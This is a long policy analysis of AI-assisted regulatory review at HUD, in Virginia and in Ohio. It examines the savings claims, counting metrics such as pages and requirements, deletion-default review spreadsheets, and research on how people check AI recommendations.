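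| What the proposal contained | Share of the 22 rules |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the problem | 64% |
| Something measurable to judge success by | 36% |
| Arrangements for collecting data, or existing data | 23% |
| A way to separate the rule's effect from other causes | 0% |
| A date for checking the results | 0% |

The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the team chose some rules for their prominence. But the absence of any plans fits what Aldy had reported to ACUS a year earlier. The Department of Transportation did best, helped by its existing records of crashes and flight delays. For example, it predicted that electronic logs of truck drivers' hours would prevent 1,425 to 1,714 crashes a year, a forecast that someone can check later.

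Britain has tried to make this planning compulsory. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, a minister who regulates business through secondary legislation must provide for a review, normally within five years, or state publicly that a review would not be appropriate. A review deadline helps only if someone has also arranged to collect the data.

### What reviewers missed

Without measurements, reviewers relied mainly on complaints and estimates of compliance costs, and they missed a good deal, especially about benefits. The best-known successes of the Obama reviews are cost savings, such as $5 billion over five years from lighter reporting and other requirements for hospitals, and these were also forecasts. A reviewer who sees only costs can't distinguish a wasteful requirement from an expensive one that saves lives.

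Reviewers also tended to examine rules one at a time. Some overlaps can be found by reading the rules. The EPA, for example, noticed that the Department of Agriculture already covered certain requirements on dairies and dropped its own, which it expected to save about $650 million over five years. Other interactions appear only in the rules' effects. If two rules reduce the same pollutant, removing one may do little harm while the other remains in force, but removing both could do a lot of harm. Aldy urged the White House to develop ways to estimate the combined burden of federal rules, and the same reasoning applies to their combined benefits.

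Rules that ought to be stricter are the hardest to find this way, because few firms complain that a rule is too weak. For example, the appliance study found that prices were lower than the Energy Department had expected and that most of the appliances were at least as good as before, which is a reason to consider a tighter standard. The exception was front-loading washing machines, whose owners won a nationwide settlement over mold. Morgenstern adds that the researchers' quality ratings relied heavily on laboratory tests, which can miss problems that appear in daily use.

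In 1991, after two evaluations of its brake light requirement for passenger cars, NHTSA strengthened the rule by extending it to light trucks. Lutter is cautious about crediting the evaluations, because officials told him they could rarely trace a policy change to a particular one. NHTSA also draws on crash tests and engineering studies.

### Virginia's $1.4 billion

Virginia has published the most prominent savings figure of any state that uses AI to review its rules. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management reports that the changes under Governor Youngkin save residents over $1.4 billion a year, or $420 per household. The figure is a sum of estimates for individual changes. Most of it does not come from AI, since the total had already passed $1.2 billion in early July 2025, when the state was only starting to use AI agents (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin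 Announces Achieving 25% Reduction Target for Regulatory Requirements*, 2025).

More than $700 million of that came from the building code. The state's housing department estimated in 2024 that a typical new house was $24,102 cheaper to build under Virginia's code than under the International Residential Code, a model code that a private organization writes and that states adopt with changes. The department based its estimate on a "reference house" and priced each of Virginia's changes using a construction cost database, retailers' websites and its own records.

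| Virginia's change to the model code | Saving per house |
|---|---|
| No automatic fire sprinklers | $9,387 |
| Steeper stairs with narrower treads | $6,000 |
| No fire protection on the underside of floors | $4,044 |
| Less insulation in the walls | $3,528 |
| All other changes, net | $1,143 |
| Total | $24,102 |

The department asked how much cheaper a house is than it would be under the unamended model code, but homebuyers save only if the house is cheaper than it would have been under Virginia's previous code. If the previous code already allowed houses without sprinklers, for instance, continuing to allow them produced no new savings. The department's table doesn't separate new changes from ones it carried over.

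The estimate also leaves out the benefits of the requirements. More than half of the saving comes from omitting fire protection, but the department set no value on the injuries or damage that sprinklers might have prevented. It counted only construction costs, so it also excluded a family's higher heating bills in a house with thinner insulation. The department had discussed the code in more than 40 public meetings with builders, fire officials and others, and it ignored many small savings that would have raised the total. Still, the $24,102 is not evidence that sprinklers cost more than they are worth in a new house, though that may well be true.

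To scale the saving on one house up to $700 million a year, the state must have assumed that about 29,000 new houses are built each year and that buyers receive the whole saving. Builders may keep part of it, particularly where houses are scarce. Nobody seems to have checked what buyers paid. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management likewise describes another large item, $124.2 million a year from rewriting a stormwater handbook, as "projected savings". A 2026 Hoover Institution paper co-written by Reeve Bull, the office's former director, gives the $1.2 billion as the state's "initial estimates".

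Virginia deserves credit for requiring a cost-benefit analysis of every change to a regulation, usually in ten pages or fewer. The office says only about 2 percent of federal regulations get one. Virginia's agencies have produced over a thousand analyses, each containing a forecast that a later evaluator could test.

### What the tools can read

A tool that works from legal text has even less information about a rule's effects. The Code of Federal Regulations omits the preambles in which agencies explain the effects they expect from a rule, and SweetREX uses only the text of each section and the statutes behind it. The text of the brake light rule specifies where the lamp must go but not how many crashes the lamp prevents.

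DOGE promised HUD an estimate of each rule's economic impact but did not explain where the numbers would come from. A language model could find the issuing agency's original forecast, which for the brake light would be the 33 percent figure. It might instead find Kahane and Hertz's evaluation, which would be more helpful to a busy reviewer, but Lutter's search suggests that such evaluations are rare.

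The estimate would also have arrived too late to matter for many rules. HUD (2025) told its reviewers that if they agreed with the software that a section was not required by statute and could be deleted, they needed to fill in only two more columns, for a legal recommendation and a contact person. A reviewer could therefore approve a deletion without considering what the section had achieved. According to DOGE's reviewer guide, the tool's "focus" is on deletions, and staff have to make any major revisions or additions by hand in the draft documents, so a reviewer who wanted a stricter safety rule would get little help from the spreadsheet.

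Even so, DOGE's slides projected $3.3 trillion a year in economic benefits for the whole effort, roughly a tenth of US GDP, according to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposts press coverage. DOGE cannot have based that figure on measured effects, because hardly any of the rules have been evaluated. HUD likewise announced in 2026 that the deregulation of 2025 was "projected" to save Americans $212 billion.

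Such claims predate AI. In 1995 Clinton's reviewers announced that agencies had found $28 billion a year in reduced burdens, without explaining the calculation. Lutter objected that deleting a rule about buggy whips is good housekeeping but saves nothing, because nobody was still spending money to comply with it. Estimating savings therefore requires separating such rules from those that still impose costs, and a rule's text may not show which kind it is.

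### Could AI make evaluation cheaper?

Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that evaluation has been rare partly because it was laborious, and that AI now does much of that work well. The study of wastewater loans combined more than half a dozen federal and state data sources to follow hundreds of treatment plants. The appliance study used prices and quality ratings collected from consumer magazines and product manuals. A current language model can read thousands of manuals, match plants that two databases list under different names, and write the code for the statistics. If that reduced months of work to days, agencies could evaluate rules that are too minor to interest academics.

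The tools in use so far do not attempt to measure what a rule has done in practice. Virginia's office says its AI tools can assess costs and benefits, but it gives no example of one that measured outcomes. NHTSA's archive would be a good place to test whether a model can do this. An agency could give a model the raw crash files behind one of the 92 evaluations and see whether it reached the same result. The testers would need to use unpublished evaluations, or the model might reproduce the result from its training data. They would also have to check its choice of comparison group, because counting rear-end crashes without allowing for the age of the cars could produce a precise figure that was quite wrong.

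AI would help much less where the data do not exist. Even skilled economists at Resources for the Future could not evaluate whole classes of rules. When a rule applies to every firm at once and nobody recorded conditions beforehand, analysts have no baseline or unaffected firms for comparison, and faster analysis won't supply them. Someone has to collect the data, which takes planning, money and often OMB's approval.

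The lack of outcome evidence is the most serious failure that AI-assisted reviews have inherited from manual ones. A better model might misread fewer statutes, but it would still have no evidence of a rule's effects if nobody had measured them. AI tools make the problem worse by letting an agency propose deletions far faster than anyone can evaluate the rules.

Agencies could at least learn from the rules they remove. With each repeal, an agency could publish the results it expects and the date it will check them, as NHTSA did when it introduced the brake light. One suitable case is Virginia, which cut the training it requires of cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, for an expected saving of $2.7 million a year. Its results could be compared with those of states that still require 1,500 hours.

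## Counting the cuts

Because agencies seldom measure what their rules have done, governments have mostly judged reviews by how much regulation they removed. They have counted pages, words, rules and binding requirements, and compared the number of repeals with the number of new rules. Officials can produce any of these figures without studying the effects of any rule, and agencies can improve them without making compliance easier.

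### How a count can fall while the burden stays

| Measure | Who has used it | How it can improve without relieving anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Clinton in 1995, Trump in 2020 | Agencies delete text about programs that have ended |
| Words | Ohio; Virginia, for its guidance documents | Editors state the same duty more briefly |
| Rules or sections | DOGE in its 2025 plan | An agency merges two sections into one |
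| Requirements ("shall", "must") | Virginia; Ohio in a 2022 law | An agency replaces its own text with a reference to an outside standard that contains the same duties |
| Repeals for each new rule | Trump in 2017 and 2025 | Agencies repeal many trivial rules, or label few new ones "regulatory" |

Page counts are at least easy to check. In July 2020 Trump claimed to have removed nearly 25,000 pages of regulations. *Deregulatory Deceptions* (Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro, 2020) compared this with the official page count of the Code of Federal Regulations, which rose from 185,053 in 2016 to 185,984 at the end of 2019. The only dip in those years was 940 pages, or half of one percent. Clinton had promised to cut 16,000 pages, but the Code shrank by only 4.4 percent in 1996, or roughly 6,000 pages, presumably because agencies kept adding new pages while they removed old ones.

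Requirement counts come closer to measuring what people have to do. Researchers at the Mercatus Center use software to count words such as "shall" and "must" in legal codes. The Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations* cites their counts of about 1.08 million restrictions in the federal code, more than 420,000 in California's and fewer than 65,000 in Arizona's.

In *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), the law professor Jodi Short lists nine faults in counts of regulatory requirements. A rule that tells mine operators to put their correct address on a form counts the same as one that requires elaborate safety procedures underground. Many requirements bind the government and protect the firms it regulates, for instance by guaranteeing them a fair process. Others repeat a statute word for word, so the obligation would remain even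 if the agency deleted the rule. Agencies write some rules as questions and answers, and "Must I do X?" adds to the total even when the answer is no.

Short concludes that counts give no rational basis for regulatory policy. That seems too strong if a researcher only wants a rough idea of how fast a code is growing, since most of the faults in the counts would be there every year. The faults matter much more once an agency has a target to meet, because its staff then have a reason to look for the requirements that are easiest to remove, which are usually ones that nobody minds.

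### The two-for-one years

Trump's 2017 order, which required agencies to identify two regulations to repeal for each new one, was the biggest federal test of a numerical target before AI. Agencies easily exceeded the target by the official count. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 13771* lists 538 deregulatory actions and 97 regulatory ones from 2017 to 2020, or 5.5 to 1.

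The two sides of that ratio have different definitions. A deregulatory action was any final action that reduced costs, however slightly. A regulatory action had to impose costs and be "significant", the label for rules important enough for White House review. Reason's *Trump Brags About Deregulation, but a Huge Number of His Deregulatory Actions* reports that only 57 of the 176 deregulatory actions in 2018 were significant, while all 14 new rules were. As the headline suggests, agencies had started work on many of the deregulatory actions under Obama. The Competitive Enterprise Institute favors deregulation, and its *A provisional look at the Trump 2.0 deregulation record* gives a ratio of 2.5 to 1 for the four years when it leaves out the lesser rollbacks.

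| Fiscal year | Deregulatory actions | New regulatory actions | Official ratio | Ratio of significant actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 67 | 3 | 22 to 1 | not given |
| 2018 | 176 | 14 | 12 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2019 | 150 | 35 | 4 to 1 | not given |
| 2020 | 145 | 45 | 3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| All four years | 538 | 97 | 5.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Trump's campaign website still had the 22-to-1 ratio in November 2020, even though that ratio covered only the first year, when agencies issued three new significant rules. The ratio fell every year after that, mainly because agencies went back to issuing rules.

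Coglianese and his co-authors also did their own count, using the agenda that agencies publish twice a year, which lists nearly all their rules and the stage each has reached. From the fall of 2017 to the spring of 2020, it listed 1,969 completed actions by executive agencies. The administration had labeled 492 of them deregulatory and 87 regulatory, and had excluded the other 1,390 from the comparison as "exempt" or "other". Some exclusions were reasonable, since a rule that adjusts Medicare payments, for example, mostly transfers money. But the researchers doubted that such reasons could explain excluding 71 percent of the actions.

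Their most quoted finding is that agencies completed three other actions for every deregulatory one. That ratio somewhat understates deregulation because it treats every unclassified action as new regulation. Their figures for the largest rules are stronger because they rely on the administration's own labels. Among rules with an economic effect of over $100 million a year, agencies completed 42 deregulatory actions and 38 regulatory ones, close to 1 to 1. The White House's annual lists also included delays to rules, repeals of guidance and withdrawals of proposals that had never taken effect.

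The number of deregulatory actions is also a poor guide to the savings agencies report. Agencies took 150 deregulatory actions in 2019 and 145 in 2020. They reported savings of $13.5 billion for 2019, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *OIRA's Regulatory Reform Report for Fiscal Year 2019* (2019), and $144 billion for 2020. The Department of Transportation and the EPA reported about $96 billion each in 2020, from 40 actions between them, and new costs elsewhere offset some of that.

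OMB defended counting small repeals, saying that it encouraged agencies to remove burdens of any size and that Canada and Britain used similar conventions. The order may also have discouraged new rules. The federal government published an average of 3,204 final rules a year from 2017 to 2019, 12 percent fewer than in Obama's first three years, but the number had also fallen 12 percent between George W. Bush's first three years and Obama's. Dan Goldbeck of the American Action Forum told Government Executive (2026) that a slower pace of new rules may matter more than repeals because it spares industry surprises. He has a point, but the purpose of the two-for-one requirement was to review old rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) finds the same mismatch between the two sides of the ratio in the 129 to 1 that the White House reported for 2025.

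### Virginia's answer to the critics

Coglianese made a similar criticism of Virginia in 2025. He told VPM News that 25 or 35 percent of a state's pages or words might be ones "that nobody reads anymore", in which case cutting them would bring little economic benefit.

Virginia's reformers reply that they counted requirements, meaning anything a regulated party must or must not do, rather than pages. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management calls the number of regulations and the number of pages "fairly crude metrics" because regulations and pages can vary so much in what they demand. Its director, Reeve Bull, had warned in a paper for the Mercatus Center that under a simple count of rules, an agency could swap two trivial regulations for one massive one. The state also left out requirements dictated by statute and duties that fall on the government, which deals with two of Short's objections.

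The state also gave agencies partial credit for easing a requirement without deleting it. When the cosmetology board cut compulsory training hours by a third, it earned a third of the credit it would have received for abolishing those requirements. Partial credit is why the final table shows the Marine Resources Commission with 672.1 requirements left. The Heritage Foundation's *Virginia's Regulatory Reforms Are Role Model for Other States* praises the method because counting only regulations would let agencies leave the heaviest burdens in place.

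Virginia's method is better than counting pages or repeals, and the office deserves credit for publishing the results by agency. The table shows where the cuts came from.

| Agency | Requirements before | Requirements after | Removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Community Development | 161,262 | 113,025 | 48,237 | 29.9% |
| Transportation | 73,618 | 29,845 | 43,773 | 59.5% |
| All other agencies | 100,631 | 72,857 | 27,774 | 27.6% |
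| State total | 335,511 | 215,727 | 119,784 | 35.7% |

Two departments accounted for 92,010 of the 119,784 requirements removed, or 77 percent. The other agencies together cut 27.6 percent of their requirements, above the governor's original target of 25 percent but well short of the headline figure. One change in how the transportation department regulates access to state highways removed 21,684 requirements, almost a quarter of the 89,000 cuts the state had counted by July 2025.

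The office also reports that 46 of 66 agencies reached the 25 percent threshold, but this count includes 20 agencies, mostly universities, that the table shows had too few requirements to take part. Of the other 46, 26 reached 25 percent and 20 did not. The health department, with over 14,000 requirements, cut 0.8 percent. That may well have been right for rules on hospitals and restaurants, but a target for cutting requirements doesn't distinguish a careful review that finds little to cut from no review at all.

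### Requirements in other people's documents

Nearly half of the requirements that Virginia removed, over 57,000, came from documents incorporated by reference, such as technical standards. Agencies had cited 476 of these documents. The Pioneer Institute estimates that the documents held about 240,000 of the state's 335,000 requirements at the start, so most of the requirements Virginia counted were not in the state's own regulations.

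The numbers could fall so quickly because an agency that dropped a citation to a manual of several thousand pages removed every "shall" and "must" in it. The office gives three reasons why agencies found they could drop these citations. In many cases they had stopped enforcing the document. In others they had never meant the public to follow all of it but had failed to specify which parts were binding. Sometimes they had mistakenly incorporated a document that was only meant to suggest ways of complying.

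Removing such a document does some good. A careful firm might have been following a standard that the agency had forgotten, and a competitor or an inspector could have revived it. People also had to pay to read some of these documents, even though they were part of the law. But if an agency wasn't enforcing a standard and most firms had stopped reading it, deleting 10,000 of its requirements saved them very little. The office did not say how many of the 57,000 fell into each of its three groups, so readers can't judge how much relief they represent.

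*Making the Grade* (Lawson 2024), a report for the Buckeye Institute, which supports deregulation, found that some Ohio agencies had deleted restrictions from their rules and then cited a standard, often from a professional association, that imposed the same duties. This lowered the agency's count without reducing the burden. Lawson graded the state C-minus for this but B for its progress overall. Virginia's method closes this loophole by also counting requirements in cited documents, which gave its agencies a lot of text written by others to cut.

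### The housing department's arithmetic

The housing department had judged 158,785 of its 161,262 requirements critical, which exempted them from the cuts. Deleting the other 2,477 would have reduced the department's count by 1.5 percent, far short of its 25 percent target.

In its 2024 report, the department explains that it took "a different approach" to comply with the target. It started with $24,102, its estimate of how much Virginia's amendments to the model code saved on a new house. It then looked for a figure to divide this by and found $93,870, a 2021 estimate by the National Association of Home Builders of how much all regulation adds to the price of a new home. The result was 25.7 percent, just above the target.

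The two figures are a poor match because the $93,870 covers zoning, workplace safety and other matters that the department does not control, though dividing by the cost of the building code alone would have produced a larger percentage. The bigger problem is that some of the $24,102 may come from exemptions older than the governor's target, so an agency could earn credit for keeping them.

The department's report gives its saving as 25.7 percent of the cost of regulation and doesn't convert this into a number of requirements. The office's final table nevertheless lists 48,237 requirements as removed by the department, or 29.9 percent. Applying 25.7 percent to all 161,262 requirements would give about 41,400, leaving roughly 6,800 to come from other changes, but the office doesn't show its calculation. If the office did apply the percentage to the total, a saving on stairs, sprinklers and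 insulation in a new house also reduced the counts for the fire prevention code, which has 39,962 requirements, and for amusement rides, which have 8,658.

Some of the changes behind the credit were real. Virginia lets builders use steeper stairs than the model code allows, which take up less space in a small house. But if most of the 48,237 is credit of this kind, nearly all of the code's earlier requirements are still in place. Without the housing department's contribution, Virginia would have removed 71,547 of its 335,511 requirements, or 21.3 percent, and missed its original target.

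The cosmetology board's partial credit is easier to defend, because the board reduced one requirement by a third and received a third of the credit for it. The housing department converted a dollar saving into a percentage, and the state converted that percentage into a number of requirements, so no one can trace the final figure to particular lines of text.

### What the AI can claim in Virginia

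Most of Virginia's 35.7 percent reduction came before its AI pilot, though the state often presents the two together. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2025), the July 11 press release that announced the pilot, reports that agencies had already streamlined 26.8 percent of their requirements and cut 47.9 percent of the words in their guidance documents. A spokesman for the governor said AI had played no part in reaching the first 25 percent, according to a Virginia Mercury story reprinted in the Royal Examiner.

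That leaves 8.9 percentage points, or about 30,000 requirements, a quarter of the final total. This is the most the AI pilot could have contributed. Its real share was probably much smaller, because agencies would have kept cutting without it and some changes must already have been in preparation. The office does not attribute any number of requirements to the software. Bull later wrote in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the project found "a wide variety of additional streamlining opportunities", but he doesn't say how many of them agencies adopted.

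The limit is even tighter for guidance documents, where the reduction went from 47.9 percent in July to 49.7 percent in January, or about 430,000 more words out of 24 million. The software could scan every document, but many agencies lacked the staff time to act on its suggestions. The office thinks adopting them could cut another 20 percent of the remaining words.

The governor's office had also expected the tool to help "the handful of agencies" that were struggling to reach 25 percent. Six months later, 20 of the 46 agencies with requirements to cut were still below 25 percent. Six months is a short time to change a regulation, so this isn't strong evidence against the software. But the pilot provides no evidence yet that AI led to larger cuts, let alone more useful ones.

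### Ohio's third

The software's effect is harder to isolate in Ohio, because state law was also requiring cuts at the time. Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* reported that Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted's office credited the analysis with removing 2.2 million words by the end of 2023. That was about 13 percent of the code, which Husted put at about 17.4 million words. He estimated that the state could eventually cut a third of the code, and was asking the legislature for permission to continue.

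Deloitte, which sells the tool, now advertises the estimate as an achievement. Its *Address your most complex challenges with AI* says RegExplorer "cut Ohio's regulatory code by one-third" in five years. The Pioneer Institute, which supports the project, writes only that Ohio is "on track" for roughly a third, which it gives as about 5 million words. That would be 29 percent of Husted's total. The institute says the tool has so far flagged about 900 obsolete rules and 2 million words for review, which does not mean they have been removed.

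The same thing happened to the savings in staff time. Ohio estimated that dropping requirements for in-person dealings with the state would save 58,000 hours of labor over the next decade, but Deloitte describes those hours as already "recovered".

A 2022 Ohio law, Senate Bill 9, ordered state agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30 percent by June 30, 2025, in three yearly steps of 10 percent. It also required them to remove two restrictions for each new one. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025) says that 26 of the 28 agencies met the final target. One of the other two had not kept an accurate inventory of its rules, so legislators could not tell whether it had complied. A legislative committee summoned agencies that fell behind to explain themselves, and according to Lawson, this got all of them on track within months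 of the first deadline.

An agency that had to cut 30 percent or answer to legislators would have found cuts with or without RegExplorer. The legislature's announcement does not mention the software. Husted told Axios that he could not have done the work without AI, because no human being could make sense of the whole code. The tool probably saved his staff a great deal of searching. But Virginia, with a similar target and a central office to enforce it, streamlined 26.8 percent of its requirements in about three years without AI. The two states counted differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the target contributed more to the cuts than the software did.

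The content of the Ohio cuts also fits Coglianese's criticism. The rules for discontinued lottery games ran to thousands of pages, which few people probably read. According to the Pioneer Institute, another 600,000 of the flagged words were in the building code. Axios reports that repetition there made it hard to see where Ohio's code differed from national standards. Removing the repetition would help builders find the differences, but they would still have to follow the national standard wherever the state had adopted it.

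### A cheaper way to reach a target

Governments rewarded agencies for the number of cuts long before they had AI, as with Clinton's page target, the two-for-one order and the first three years of Virginia's program. Officials like counts because a president or governor can set a number, agencies can report progress toward it, and voters can understand it. Bull makes a fair case that reviews without a target have done worse. He describes the results of earlier federal reviews as "paltry" and notes that they usually left agencies free to change nothing.

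Counting requirements takes much less work with AI. Virginia's agencies had to find their 335,511 requirements themselves, and the housing department's staff went through every section of several model codes to decide whether a statute dictated it. In the 2025 pilot, software did that kind of sorting, and Bull thinks AI can do in hours what might take a reviewer months or years. SweetREX reports how many words each deletion would remove. With such a tool, an agency that needs a 30 percent cut can list every dead citation, repeated phrase and forgotten manual in its code, and may reach the target before anyone has to argue about a rule that costs firms money. Reviewers working by hand also preferred easy cuts, but they had to read a lot of other text to find them and sometimes noticed a real problem in the process.

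The same software could support a better measure. Bull proposes a "heat map" that marks which rules have high costs and low benefits, so that officials look at those first. His office found that an AI tool could draft a very rough cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds, or search for published studies and draft a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes. When the tool finds no source, it guesses and labels the guess. Nobody has measured the effects of most rules, so many of the entries would be guesses. Even so, weighting requirements by a rough estimate of cost would be better than counting an address line on a form the same as a mine safety procedure.

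A simpler reform would be to record, for each requirement removed, whether the agency had been enforcing it and whether anyone had been complying. Agency staff usually know what they enforce, and they could ask a few firms about compliance. Virginia's office evidently knew that agencies had stopped enforcing many of the documents they dropped. If it had published those separately, residents could have seen how much of the 35.7 percent cut reduced real burdens.

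## How staff check the tool's recommendations

An agency under pressure to reach a target still needs its own staff to accept or reject each cut. Lawyers or program managers who know the subject can stop a mistaken deletion before the agency publishes it. How often they do so depends a good deal on how much time they have and how much work it takes to disagree with the tool.

### The old habit of keeping rules

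In manual reviews, the people who judged a rule usually ran the program it belonged to, and sometimes they had written the rule themselves. They knew best what it was for, but they had reasons to favor keeping it. A reviewer who drops an important rule may have to explain the decision to Congress or a court, while hardly anyone notices when a reviewer keeps a pointless one.

Skipping a review also had the same result as deciding to keep the rule, because the rule stayed in force either way. Virginia's neglected four-year reviews fit this pattern. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management accused agencies of "rubber-stamping" their regulations. It had a motive to describe the habit harshly because it wanted credit for ending it, but federal agencies similarly neglected their Section 610 reviews.

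Some reluctance to repeal a rule is sensible, since firms and residents have usually adapted to it and its purpose may not be obvious from the text. But outsiders can't tell whether staff kept a rule after careful thought or out of habit, so reformers had good reason to make keeping one take some effort. HHS tried this with expiry dates in its SUNSET rule, and DOGE with the layout of a spreadsheet.

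### Deletion as the default case

In late May and early June 2025, Scott Langmack emailed HUD colleagues a set of spreadsheets and several pages of instructions. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE*, a critical history of the organization, lists him among DOGE's people at the department. Under the instructions, reviewers were to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case" and write down any disagreement. For each section, they could choose "agree", "disagree" or "exclude", with no option for "not sure". "Exclude" was mainly for sections with a procedural complication, such as one already in a separate rulemaking.

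| Does a statute require the section, according to the tool? | Reviewer's response | Result | Explanation requested | Further work on the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Agree | Delete | None | Legal recommendation and contact details |
| No | Disagree | Keep | Three or four sentences | Check each clause for partial deletion |
| Yes | Agree | Keep | None | Check each clause for partial deletion |
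| Yes | Disagree | Delete | About one sentence | Legal recommendation and contact details |

Deleting a section always took reviewers less work than keeping it. Even when they agreed with the tool that a statute required a section, they had to search its clauses for something to remove. They also had to write three or four sentences to keep a clause the tool recommended deleting, but only one to delete a clause it recommended keeping.

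Reviewers also had to meet a higher standard to keep a section than to delete one. To support keeping it, the instructions suggested explaining why its subject was "essential" to the department's core mission, its legal duties or the integrity of a program. Many useful rules are not essential. Reviewers could delete a section for almost any reason, including that it was outdated or reduced efficiency.

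This reverses what the law requires, since an agency must justify repealing a rule but doesn't have to explain keeping one. When the tool recommended a deletion, it at least supplied a rationale that lawyers could examine. A full explanation was most needed when a reviewer deleted a section that the department's own tool had marked as required by Congress, yet the file might then contain only a single sentence from the reviewer.

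DOGE also planned for its staff to go over the changes that reviewers suggested, with attorneys "when they are available". This second check would miss deletions that the tool wrongly recommended and one employee wrongly accepted, because a reviewer who agreed with the tool had suggested no change. Afane and colleagues' recheck of STARA's answers had the same weakness.

The spreadsheet had columns where the program group and its lead counsel could mark their reviews as complete. But according to DOGE's later reviewer guide, these columns were for the department's own tracking, and the software did not use them. Staff could therefore generate a draft repeal before a lawyer had approved the deletion. DOGE expected lawyers to edit the drafts, but a lawyer who first sees a deletion in a finished notice is more likely to correct the wording than to question whether the rule should be repealed.

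In one improvement on the earlier instructions, DOGE asked in the guide that reviewers explain any disagreement with the tool's reasoning when they accept its recommendation. This could catch a right answer with a wrong legal basis before it reaches the public notice.

### Over 100 sections a day

DOGE's figure of 1,083 HUD decisions in under two weeks works out to more than 108 sections per working day. Whether that pace was reckless depends on how many people did the work, which DOGE did not report. Five full-time reviewers would have had about 22 minutes per section, and twenty would have had about an hour and a half.

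Twenty-two minutes is probably too little time for a lawyer to read a section on rent subsidies, the statutes the tool attached, and any it missed, though it might be enough for a section that defines a term. The reviewers also had other work.

According to the Washington Post article in JL's *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government* (2025), a HUD spokesperson disputed that the department had completed any decisions on using AI to cut regulations. DOGE may have counted first responses from program staff as decisions. In October 2026 it was still unclear whether the department had ever used the tool, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (2026), although three employees had told the Post that staff reviewed regulations with it. The most likely explanation is that HUD tried the tool and published nothing that anyone can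 trace to it. The evidence on how well staff checked the recommendations therefore consists mostly of the instructions and one employee's account of misread statutes.

### The 93 percent saving

DOGE told HUD that its software would save 93 percent of the time that deregulation takes and multiply output by 15. On the original slide, DOGE estimated that each regulatory section takes an average of 36 hours by hand and 2.4 hours with the tool, over four steps, only one of which is analyzing public comments. FedScoop instead reported those figures as the time needed to analyze more than 100,000 comments.

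| Step | Hours by hand | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the statute requires and choose what to keep | 6 (by subtraction) | 1.2 (by subtraction) |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyze and answer comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total per section | 36 | 2.4 |

The last three steps take 30 hours under the current system and 1.2 hours with the tool, and the first step presumably accounts for the rest of each total. The totals fit DOGE's other claims, because 2.4 hours is a fifteenth of 36 hours, a saving of 93 percent. The 36-hour total also matches DOGE's figure of 3.6 million hours to remove 100,000 regulations under the current system. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* repeats that figure with approval.

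A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the baseline for comments was "wildly incorrect", since analyzing them often took weeks even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. The official was responding to the 36-hour figure, but DOGE's figure for the comments was only 10 hours, which taken literally means reading 10,000 comments an hour by hand. DOGE could reply that its figures are per section. If a rule had 30 sections, the comments would take one person 300 hours, or more than seven weeks, which is close to the official's experience.

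The official also pointed out that rules vary widely, which an average hides. Ten hours would be too long for the many minor rules that attract only a handful of comments, while a disputed housing rule could take a team months. The Post could not tell how DOGE got its numbers, and the slides don't mention timing any staff at work.

Language models can draft documents and group comments quickly, so a large saving on the last three steps is plausible. By DOGE's estimates, those steps account for 28.8 of the 33.6 hours saved. But the estimates leave staff very little time to check the results, with 12 minutes per section for the comments and half an hour for a final rule that DOGE expected them to edit.

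Reviewing 1,083 sections at 1.2 hours each would take about 1,300 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for about 16 people. Doing the same research by hand would take about 6,500 hours. If HUD assigned fewer than 16 people to a two-week review, they spent less time on each section than DOGE's optimistic estimate of 1.2 hours.

### What experiments on checking have found

The HUD instructions set a default and required extra work from anyone who departed from it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Forty-two percent chose to donate when the default was not to, and 82 percent remained donors when the default was to donate, though changing the answer took a single click. Reversing the default in HUD's spreadsheet took more than a click, but the default's effect was probably smaller because a HUD lawyer knows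 far more about housing law than most people know about organ donation.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the reviewers' task, in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labeling exercise. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. This requirement reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favored automation. The participants were not officials and had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an agency. The direction of the effect is still worrying for HUD, whose reviewers had to write a paragraph whenever they rejected a deletion.

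Legal training only partly helps staff catch a tool's errors. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students completed six legal tasks, some with AI and some without. Both tools tested made the students considerably more productive. Work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model, contained more invented material than work done without AI. Work done with Vincent AI, a product that retrieves legal sources for the model, contained about as much as work done without AI. The students were responsible for what they handed in, but they still missed some of the model's inventions. Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview, but reviewers may also become less watchful as errors become rarer.

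Officials do not seem to trust software blindly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment came soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in child benefits, which may have made the civil servants warier. The comparison also leaves open whether participants deferred too much to both sources.

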